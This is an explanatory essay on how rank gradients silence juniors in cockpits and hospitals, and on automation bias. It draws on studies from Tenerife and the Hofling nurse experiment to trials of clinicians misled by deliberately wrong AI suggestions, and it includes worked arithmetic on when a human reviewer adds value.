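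The form of the engineer's challenge matters too. Meurs had stated a fact that the captain could not dispute, whereas Schreuder asked a question that the captain could answer with "yes". Schreuder also asked the captain, who held the mistaken belief, rather than the controller, who knew that Pan Am hadn't reported the runway clear and could have given an independent answer. Asking the ward's drug program to recalculate from the wrong weight has the same weakness.

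### Why a junior believes the senior

Milanovich and colleagues tested how much rank alone changes people's opinion of a colleague. They gave student aviators identical biographies of two people, one labeled "pilot" and the other "copilot". The students rated the pilot higher for competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and even for teaching ability, which has little to do with who commands an aircraft. The researchers call this *status generalization*, meaning that people treat a visible rank as evidence of general ability.

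Some of the effect may be sound reasoning. Airlines don't promote people at random, so a student who knows only that one of two similar pilots is in command has some reason to think that one flies better. For example, a student who guessed that the KLM captain in 1977 was the better teacher would have been right. The experiment used written biographies, so it can't show how much the effect matters in a working cockpit.

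Even a justified belief in the captain's ability doesn't justify silence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a captain judges correctly whether a runway is clear 99% of the time and a first officer 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the captain is the one in error is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8.3%.

With the figures used earlier, a halt is worthwhile if the chance that the captain is wrong exceeds 1%, so the first officer should say "stop" even though he rightly believes that the captain is probably right. If he thinks that the captain errs only once in 1,000 times, the chance that the captain is wrong in this case falls to about 0.9%. That is slightly too low to justify a halt, but about 90 times the 0.01% needed to justify a recheck.

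Fabre (2022), in *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, studied how a captain's presence affects pilots' decisions to land or go around. Seventeen student pilots, close to qualifying, judged 50 landing scenarios at four levels of risk, first alone and then with a uniformed Airbus A380 captain. The captain followed a script in which he chose to land in all but the most extreme scenarios. In the paired session, the students gave one decision before hearing his and another afterwards.

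The students took more risk in the highly risky scenarios once they knew the captain wanted to land, and the increase was larger among those who saw him as more authoritarian. In the moderately risky scenarios, they had also taken more risk before he said anything. Fabre suggests they wanted to look competent. A phrase for objecting would not have helped them at that point, because they had no order or decision to object to. Practice may also explain some of this early increase, since the paired session came second.

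The students' trust in the captain had almost no correlation with how far they shifted (0.109), but a sample of 17 is too small to show that trust doesn't matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, which leaves room for a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The effect is probably larger than in an ordinary crew, because the study paired a trainee with one of the most senior figures in the profession.

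*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues, 1966) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. The researchers had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses on duty on hospital wards and order 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug for a patient. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses prepared the drug, which was in fact harmless pills, and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to a separate group of 12 nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

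Only about half of the nurses who complied said afterwards that they had noticed the excessive dose. The others had no objection to suppress, although this is usually cited as a study of obedience to rank. The drug's unfamiliarity may also have mattered, because a nurse who has never heard of a drug has to assume that the doctor knows more about it. A decade later, Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, repeated the experiment with Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The second study changed both conditions, so it doesn't show which of them helped, but it suggests that a doctor's telephone call is much less likely to persuade a nurse who knows the drug and has someone to ask.

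### Crew resource management

After Tenerife, the Spanish board recommended that crews comply exactly with instructions, that everyone use standard language on the radio, and that controllers keep the word "take-off" out of route clearances. None of these three recommendations concerned how a junior should challenge a captain.

That lesson came from a wider run of accidents. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain concentrated on another problem and the flight engineer repeatedly voiced concern about the fuel. In 1979 NASA held a workshop on accidents like these, in which the crew had the information it needed but didn't use it. Becker recounts in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (2024) that NASA's researchers had found failures of leadership, communication and coordination in several airline accidents. Povenmire also traces the idea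 to NASA's work in 1979 in *Cockpit Resource Management* (1989), a bibliography for the US Air Force.

The result was *crew resource management*, or CRM, which trains crews to share information and question one another. Early courses tried to make captains less authoritarian and first officers less timid. Later versions added workload, decision-making and managing threats such as bad weather. CRM became mandatory for all pilots in 1995. In 2003 the FAA began to call the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", so that the title described what that pilot does.

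### Phrases for raising an objection

CRM courses, and the medical courses derived from them, teach *graded assertiveness*, a sequence of increasingly firm statements that ends in taking action. In the 1990s, the pilot and psychologist Robert Besco proposed one version called PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

Suppose a captain is flying an approach for an airline that requires crews to go around if they are more than 10 knots too fast below 1,000 feet. At 1,000 feet the aircraft is 25 knots too fast and descending at 800 feet a minute. The first officer allows five seconds for each step, including the wait for a reply.

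| Step | What it does | What the first officer says | Height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Finds out whether the captain has noticed | "Have you seen our speed?" | 1,000 feet |
| Alert | States the problem | "We're 25 knots fast. The limit is 10." | 930 feet |
| Challenge | Says that the plan is wrong and offers another | "This approach is outside limits. We need to go around." | 870 feet |
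| Emergency | Gives an order and prepares to act on it | "Go around now." | 800 feet |

If the captain answers the probe with "Yes, going around", the sequence ends without embarrassing anyone. If he says "It's coming back", the first officer knows that the captain is aware of the speed and intends to continue, so he moves to the next step. If the order also has no effect, the first officer announces "I have control" and flies the go-around himself, at about 730 feet.

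At five seconds a step, the four steps take 20 seconds, so a first officer who starts at 300 feet will finish just above the runway. Someone with less time than that has to start at the last step. At Tenerife, the collision came 15 seconds after the engineer's first question, and both of the engineer's questions were probes.

Under the simpler *two-challenge rule*, a pilot who gets no adequate reply to two challenges assumes that the other pilot can't fly the aircraft safely and takes over. A nurse usually can't take over an operation, so in medicine the rule is to voice the concern at least twice and then go to a supervisor or someone else with the power to act.

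The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an "adequate" answer, which depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to detect a captain who has fainted, any sensible answer is enough, and "Oh, yes" would have been enough at Tenerife. Detecting a captain who is wrong requires an answer that includes a reason, such as "I heard him say he was clear", which the crew could check with the tower.

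In its team training, AHRQ, the US healthcare agency, teaches a third script, CUS, which stands for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety". The nurse with the doubtful blood-thinner rate might say, "I'm concerned about this rate, because it's double what I'd expect for a man his size." If the doctor tells her to carry on, she says, "I'm uncomfortable starting it until someone has weighed him." The third step is to say, "This is a safety issue", at which point everyone who has taken the course should stop and listen.

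Such words may be useful mainly because both people have learned them. Milanovich and colleagues warn that training juniors to be assertive has limited value on its own, because a senior can take a junior's assertiveness as disrespect, and in one case they cite it produced more hostility. A doctor who knows that CUS is hospital policy has less reason to take it as a personal attack, so it makes sense to train seniors at least as thoroughly as juniors.

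### Whether the training works

People who have taken a course generally say they approve of speaking up, but this is weak evidence of what they will do. Hofling found that what nurses said they would do differed from what nurses on duty did.

*Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker, 1996) compared ways of teaching assertiveness. Lectures and demonstrations could improve people's attitudes, but people needed practice and feedback before they behaved more assertively in a simulated task. A course taught only with slides may therefore improve questionnaire answers without making people more likely to speak up.

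Training people to speak up doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues (2009) put anesthesia trainees through a simulated case, taught them the rule in the discussion afterwards and ran a second case. The trainees challenged their seniors more often and more skillfully the second time. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from having already done one simulation. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial with about 70 qualified anesthesiologists. Before their simulated case, half attended a workshop on speaking up, but they spoke up no more than the others.

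With about 35 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to over 80% in the share who spoke up. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Trainees may also be easier to change than specialists with years of settled habits.

All three studies measured behavior in simulations, where people know that someone is watching. Researchers at the University of Texas suspected that pilots also behave differently during a check, so from 1994 they placed observers behind crews on routine flights, with a promise that nobody would be punished for what the observers saw. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training and found that it generally improved attitudes and often behavior, but could not establish whether it reduced accidents.

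### Who is flying when things go wrong

Accident records can be used to test indirectly whether rank still keeps first officers quiet. If it does, flights should go wrong more often when the captain is flying and the first officer is monitoring. Before CRM became mandatory, US investigators looked at 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in 30 of them, and in 31 the crew failed to monitor or challenge an error.

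Becker, an airline pilot, looked for the same pattern in accidents and incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. He could tell who was flying in 841 of the 2,293 suitable events. The captain was flying in 597 (71%) of those 841, and in 80% of the 204 in which the aircraft was destroyed or damaged beyond repair. If captains and first officers each fly half of all flights, events are about 2.4 times as common with the captain flying. Becker and Ayton published the same analysis in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (2024) as evidence of a "systemic safety issue".

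The assumption that captains and first officers fly equally often is crucial. Becker tested it using collisions with birds and other wildlife, which happen regardless of who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of 30 such collisions and the first officer in 16. If captains flew 71% of the time, a count that low would turn up in fewer than 1 in 100 such samples.

Captains also take over when a first officer's landing starts to go wrong, which could make captains look worse than they are. Pilots announced a handover of the controls in 55 of the events, and in 52 of these the captain took over from the first officer. Becker therefore redid the count, assigning to the first officer every event that had been counted as the captain's because the captain took over during the flight. Captains still accounted for 490 events and first officers for 351, a ratio of 1.4.

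Neither check accounts for choices made before departure. A captain who sees a storm forecast may decide to fly that landing himself, which would give captains more than their share of dangerous flights. Bird strikes wouldn't show this, because they happen in good weather too. The true ratio could therefore be smaller than either figure.

Rank is also only one explanation for whatever effect remains. Flight Safety Foundation's summary of a review of earlier studies lists two others: a captain who is flying has less attention for the overall situation, and captains may notice more, as with Dismukes and Berman's counts. The summary also mentions a 2010 study that found captains and first officers equally unlikely to challenge errors, which is hard to explain by rank alone.

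A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais (2020), which Becker describes, helps to separate these explanations. Sixty-two commercial pilots flew an approach with a tailwind that called for a go-around under company procedures. Only about half went around. Captains and first officers did not differ significantly when they were flying, but among the pilots who were monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers initiated the go-around. This suggests that many first officers recognized the problem but were less willing to act when monitoring, because if they were simply worse at recognizing it, they should also have done worse when flying.

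The captain's share of events rose between 2000 and 2020, despite CRM and the new job title. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because captains' share of the remaining events would also rise if they had become better at catching first officers' mistakes, even if first officers had improved too. But training clearly hasn't removed the difference. In later surveys, Becker found that rank still discourages intervention and that pilots of both ranks are reluctant to take the controls from a colleague.

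Airlines could instead change who watches whom. One major European airline had the first officer fly every descent down to the height at which the crew must decide whether to land, while the captain monitored. This makes the captain the person most likely to spot an error, and a captain can correct a first officer without having to overcome the gradient.

### What a gradient is good for

Albright disagrees with the many books on crew training that recommend a flat authority gradient. He describes two pilots in his own flight department who hated confrontation and left every decision to a vote. On a trip to Africa, each assumed that the other had arranged the fuel, and they landed without enough to reach their next stop. He also cites a Gulfstream crew who took turns as captain and flew as equals. They gradually stopped doing checklists and flight-control checks, and neither objected. In 2014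 they ran off the end of a runway and died.

An *inverted* gradient, in which the junior is effectively in charge, may be worse. In 1990 a Northwest captain returning after six years away deferred to a first officer who had exaggerated his experience, and their aircraft never took off. Albright chose these cases to support his view, so they can't show how often crews with flat gradients fail compared with crews with steep ones. His argument about time is stronger. When an engine breaks up over the ocean, the crew needs one person to decide and the others to carry it out quickly.

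The earlier arithmetic supports him on one point. If the captain is right in about 92% of disagreements, a crew that follows the captain will make far fewer mistakes than one that tosses a coin. That doesn't mean the captain should have the last word on whether to *continue*, because going around unnecessarily uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while landing when the crew should have gone around can kill everyone aboard.

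Fabre explains in The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision making* that airlines require the crew to carry out a go-around (abandoning the landing) if either pilot calls for one, whatever the caller's rank. The captain keeps command of everything else. First officers still call for go-arounds less often than captains do.

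## Automation bias

*Automation bias* means following an automated cue, such as an alert or a recommendation, or relying on its absence, instead of checking other available evidence. Someone who watches a reliable machine may never suspect that anything is wrong, unlike a first officer who suspects a problem but hesitates to call for a go-around.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong cue. The nurse on the ward would make one if she started the blood thinner at the program's rate even though the scale beside the bed showed 70 kilograms. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because no cue came. If the program also warns staff about bleeding but misses a case, a nurse who has come to wait for its warnings may overlook a bloodstained dressing that she would have noticed without the program.

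### What counts as automation bias

Relying on a machine is often sensible, as when people accept a calculator's sums without redoing them by hand. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that reliance is biased only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if his flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if he has no evidence against it.

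They also exclude mistakes by people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check. This makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to prevent wrong doses. The patient gets the same dose whether or not anyone had time to check it, and workload is one of the few things the hospital can change.

*Complacency* is closely related to automation bias, but it concerns how people monitor a machine rather than what they decide. A complacent operator checks the instruments less often than the risk warrants because the machine has worked well so far. This does no visible harm while the machine keeps working, but errors of omission often occur when it fails and a complacent operator doesn't notice. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same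 process.

People also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*, when they reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

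Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same person. A reviewer who rarely checks a system's output will rarely find an error, so she has little reason to trust the system less. After the first error that is too obvious to miss, she may trust it too little.

### The first experiments

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared electronic and paper checklists in a flight simulator. During a simulated engine fire, the electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots with the electronic checklist did so, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

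Such round percentages suggest small groups, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The 25% means that some pilots would have chosen the wrong engine anyway, so the electronic list can account for at most the other 50 points.

Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that both working from memory and using a list that displays the aircraft's state discourage people from gathering information. Pilots stop looking at the flaps whether they answer "flaps" from habit or read the setting off the electronic list. Part of automation bias may therefore be the same problem as the "sing-song" of the paper checklist, in which pilots answer without looking.

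Both groups of pilots in the engine-fire experiment had a checklist. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials they faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and had to press the right button for each.

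Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 of the events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, even though all the evidence they needed was on the same screen. Nearly half of them obeyed at least five, and only one obeyed none.

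Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the disparity as an alarm bell for modern cockpit design. The total scores are less alarming, because students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and students without it to only 83.68. The averages in Skitka's report show where the difference came from:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Effect of the aid |
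| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

(The figure of about 6 is the total minus the other two rows.) Skitka and colleagues' statement that people without the aid outperformed people with it can only apply to the events on which the aid failed.

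Whether such an aid is worth having depends on which mistakes do more harm. The aid added 11.2 correct responses and lost 6.2, so it does net harm once a mistake on the events it gets wrong is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake elsewhere. In the simulator, all mistakes had the same consequences, but in a real cockpit, the events that an aid misses could easily be the unusual and dangerous ones.

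The scoring makes the unaided students look more vigilant than they were. On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong button, whereas on the 88 ordinary events only the correct one counted. Both groups were scored the same way on the six, so the comparison between them is fair. But the unaided students failed to respond correctly to 18% of the ordinary events, so their 3% error rate on the six should not be taken as their general error rate.

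In a second experiment, 144 students worked with a similar aid, some alone and some in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either type of error. On average, the students missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only about 10%, and an experiment with 96 crews should have detected a difference that large. The partners therefore weren't acting as independent checks. The students also had multiplication problems to do, and they weren't pilots, but the result suggests that adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem.

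### Why people stop looking

One explanation of automation bias is that checking takes effort and people save effort where they can. Another is that people trust machines more than they should. The second explanation doesn't fit the students in Skitka's study very well. They relied on the aid even though they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. They filled in the questionnaire after the flights, though, so some of those who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had just done.

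Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence against the machine, from *strong* automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had accepted its classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

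This distinction matters when borrowing procedures from aviation. A set phrase for objecting or a standing right to stop might have helped the Patriot operators, because they had grounds for an objection, but it could not help someone who never checked the system.

Automation bias may have different causes in different workplaces, depending on how easy the evidence is to reach. In an early experiment by Skitka and her coworkers, all the relevant information was readily available, and people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted the information. In a later study, this belief was only weakly related to errors of commission. Skitka's group suggested that attention and effort matter more when the information is harder to obtain.

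Parasuraman and Manzey's account centers on attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. If nothing goes wrong, the person has saved effort with no apparent harm and watches the machine even less the next time. A failure can reverse this process, but reliable machines seldom fail. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in, as some pilots do when they "see" a lever in its usual position when it isn't. A record of where someone looked is therefore weak evidence that the person checked.

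Two findings suggest that competition for attention only partly explains automation bias. Skitka's aided students did no better on the joystick task than the others and found the work just as hard, so any attention the aid freed did not visibly go to that task. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

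Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it describes an error by its assumed cause. If a radiologist misses a tumor that the software also missed, she may have relied on the software, or the tumor may have been so faint that she would have missed it alone. Training her to be more skeptical could help in the first case but not in the second.

### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic argument that better automation makes the human backup worse. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people can't watch a display attentively for long when almost nothing happens on it. They also lose manual skills they don't practice and lose track of the state of a process they no longer control by hand.

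People have to take over from the machine when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some recent evidence on the loss of skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could explain some of the drop. Sánchez is reasonably cautious about how large or lasting such effects are.

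Bainbridge's argument doesn't imply that a less reliable machine would be safer. Suppose that a system produces 20 wrong outputs in every 1,000 and its overseer catches 80% of them, so four get through. Engineers then reduce the wrong outputs to two in 1,000, but the overseer becomes so inattentive that she misses both. The change increases total harm only if those two errors are, on average, more than twice as harmful as the earlier four. They might be, since the last errors to be eliminated are often the ones nobody foresaw. In either case, she is no longer a safeguard, and an organization that still counts her as one is mistaken.

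### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
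| --- | --- | --- |
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got only 45.5% of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is rough because there were only five of these readers. Experience does not protect people in every setting. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were *more* prone to errors of omission.

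The table exaggerates the harm from bad advice because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the gap is the benefit that readers got from correct suggestions. The AI was also invented, so it could make mistakes that a real one wouldn't. It gave ten correct answers in a row and was then wrong in 30% of the later cases. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can lead a specialist away from the right answer, but it doesn't show how often a clinic's own software will do so.

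Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The gap was presumably larger than 12 points on the three cases with deliberate errors, since the second group received sound advice on the other three.

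van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, presents a randomized trial of doctors misled by a language model as a clear demonstration of automation bias. Sánchez notes that training in AI had not protected the doctors, but counts the evidence of harm as coming from single or limited studies. Both readings seem fair. The trial shows that bad advice lowered scores on written cases, in doctors who should have been better prepared than most. With no group working unaided, it can't show whether they would have been better off without the model.

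In another randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who used it are very unlikely to have relied on it too much. They may have distrusted good answers or asked it poor questions, but either way they missed most of the help it could have given.

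### The intensive-care simulation

An experiment with intensive-care doctors gives a more favorable picture of human oversight. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, brought 38 doctors into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation, chose the doses again, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

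The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received six, of which four were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones.

The fair comparison is between 83% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones, because neither figure counts doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion. The paper's summary instead compares the 29% with 92%, which does count them. Doctors asked for another opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%.

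These doctors did much better than the radiologists, and the study's design suggests several reasons. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told the doctors that the AI had never been tested on patients during treatment. Perhaps most important, each doctor had examined the patient and named a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation. A wrong recommendation then conflicted with the dose the doctor had already chosen, whereas Skitka's students had to look for the evidence against the aid.

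Eye-tracking data from half of the doctors fit this explanation. They looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but no more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They also paid no extra attention to the AI's explanations. They seem to have recognized a bad dose by comparing it with their own, without investigating what had gone wrong.

In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor saw, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to talk the doctor out of any objection. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, withdrew their objection and accepted an unsafe recommendation.

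### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. Real systems usually make mistakes much less often, which can make a poor reviewer look accurate. If 20 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 98% of the time but catches none of the mistakes.

Describing a reviewer properly requires both the *catch rate*, which is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer stops, and the *false-rejection rate*, which is the share of good outputs the reviewer stops. The table applies several pairs of these rates to the same 1,000 outputs.

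| Reviewer | Wrong outputs stopped (of 20) | Good outputs stopped (of 980) | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches every error, with a few false alarms | 20 | 20 | 98% |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 490 | 50% |
| Stops as often as the intensive-care doctors | 17 | 284 | 71% |
| Stops everything | 20 | 980 | 2% |

The overall score can't distinguish a reviewer who does nothing from one who catches every error. The catch rate alone is also inadequate, because a reviewer who stops everything would have a perfect catch rate. A reviewer contributes some judgment only if their catch rate is higher than their false-rejection rate. For a reviewer who decides by coin toss, both rates are 50%, so the reviewer contributes no judgment.

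At the intensive-care doctors' rates, only 17 of 301 stops would be justified, or about 5.5%. As in the earlier halting rule, whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. If a stop costs $10,000 and a wrong output that gets through costs $1,000,000, approving everything costs $20 million per 1,000 outputs. Stopping outputs at the doctors' rates would cost about $6.4 million, even though it would lead to the right decision far less often than approving everything. If a wrong output costs only ten times as much as a stop, approving everything is cheaper.

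The 83% would probably be lower in a system with so few errors, because a reviewer who sees one bad recommendation in 50 may be less alert than a doctor who sees two in six. The 29% is also uncertain. Doctors gave widely varying doses to the same patient and nobody knows the best one, so some of the "false" rejections may have been reasonable disagreements.

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports results for more than 100,000 women. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. So AI support can help on balance in routine work, even though wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in experiments. The trial also shows why reporting both rates is more useful than reporting overall accuracy alone. Only about eight women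 in 1,000 had cancer, so both methods would score about 98.3% for overall accuracy, while declaring every woman healthy would score 99.2%.

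## How deference to machines differs from deference to people

Hospitals already have phrases and rules that help nurses question doctors. If nurses follow a program's wrong dose for the same reason that they follow a doctor's, the same phrases and rules ought to help them question the program. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Structured procedures help juniors challenge seniors by lowering the social cost of objecting.
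2. People fail to challenge machines for a relevantly similar reason.
3. So similar procedures should help people challenge machines.

The idea has appealed to people in aviation for some time. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, writing for NASA, describe how crew resource management spread from cockpit crews to cabin and ground staff and then to medicine, and connect it to research on automation.

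Comparing a silent first officer with a silent software reviewer is useful only if the same thing keeps them both silent. Similarly, two patients can have the same cough, but an antibiotic will cure only the one with a bacterial infection.

The first premise is weaker than it sounds. Anesthesia trainees challenged their seniors more after practicing in a simulator, but a workshop made no measurable difference to qualified anesthesiologists, and first officers still intervene less than captains do. The procedures also do more than make it socially easier to speak up. A junior who has been given a trigger knows what to look for, and a first officer doesn't have to persuade the captain when either pilot can call a go-around. A procedure that works for one of those reasons might transfer to machines even if the second premise is false.

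### Deference without a superior

A machine can't take offense or threaten anyone's job the way Pan American's chief pilot threatened Jim Wood's after Wood asked about the landing gear. Skitka's students each worked alone in a cubicle with a computer and had even less to fear than most people who work with machines, but they still followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions.

So people can defer heavily even when objecting carries no social penalty. In the halting rule, *k* was already close to zero for these students, so a procedure that lowered it further could not have helped them much.

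The students' questionnaires suggest instead that they deferred because they believed the aid was expert. Skitka reports that those who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and obey more wrong instructions (0.59). Their belief was correct, since students with the aid did better overall. They went wrong by relying on the aid's average performance in the few cases where the screen contradicted the aid. A first officer can make the same mistake without being afraid of the captain, by reasoning that the captain is usually right.

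### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared deference to machines and people directly. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in it. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. For each doctor, six suggestions were right and two were wrong.

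The radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, while the other doctors made no clear distinction. But the label did not significantly affect either group's diagnoses. Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, whichever label it carried. People's stated opinion of a machine therefore does not reliably predict whether they will resist it.

(The result doesn't prove that the label was irrelevant. The estimate for the radiologists is loose enough to allow an effect that doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis.)

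About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both of the cases with bad advice wrong. Gaube and colleagues call these doctors "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that they are a distinct type whom a hospital could identify and retrain. The radiologists went wrong on about half of the cases with bad advice, so if they were all equally likely to go wrong, 25% would have got both wrong by chance. The other doctors went wrong on about 62%, which would give 39%. Both figures are close to the study's results. The doctors' experience, attitudes and other measured traits did not predict who was susceptible either.

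The similar effect of the two labels is weak support for the second premise, because it doesn't show that doctors follow a real colleague and a machine for the same reason. Gaube and colleagues ran the experiment on a website, and the "experienced radiologist" was only a line of text, so there was no colleague to be embarrassed by a disagreement or hold it against anyone. The doctors followed bad advice under both labels, even though disagreeing had no social consequences in either case.

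The researchers suggest that seeing a diagnosis first anchored the doctors to it and led them to look for features that agreed with it. Human and machine advice share this effect, and procedures for speaking up to a superior don't address it. Having doctors examine the case before they see the advice might help. Doctors usually do this before asking a colleague, whereas software often shows its answer at once. A colleague can also explain a diagnosis and express doubt, but the advice in this experiment included no explanation or sign of doubt.

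Encouragingly, the doctors were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, so some may have had a slight doubt that they did not pursue. A procedure that made it easy to act on a slight doubt could help them. It would do so by making a second look routine rather than by reducing fear, since they had nobody to be afraid of.

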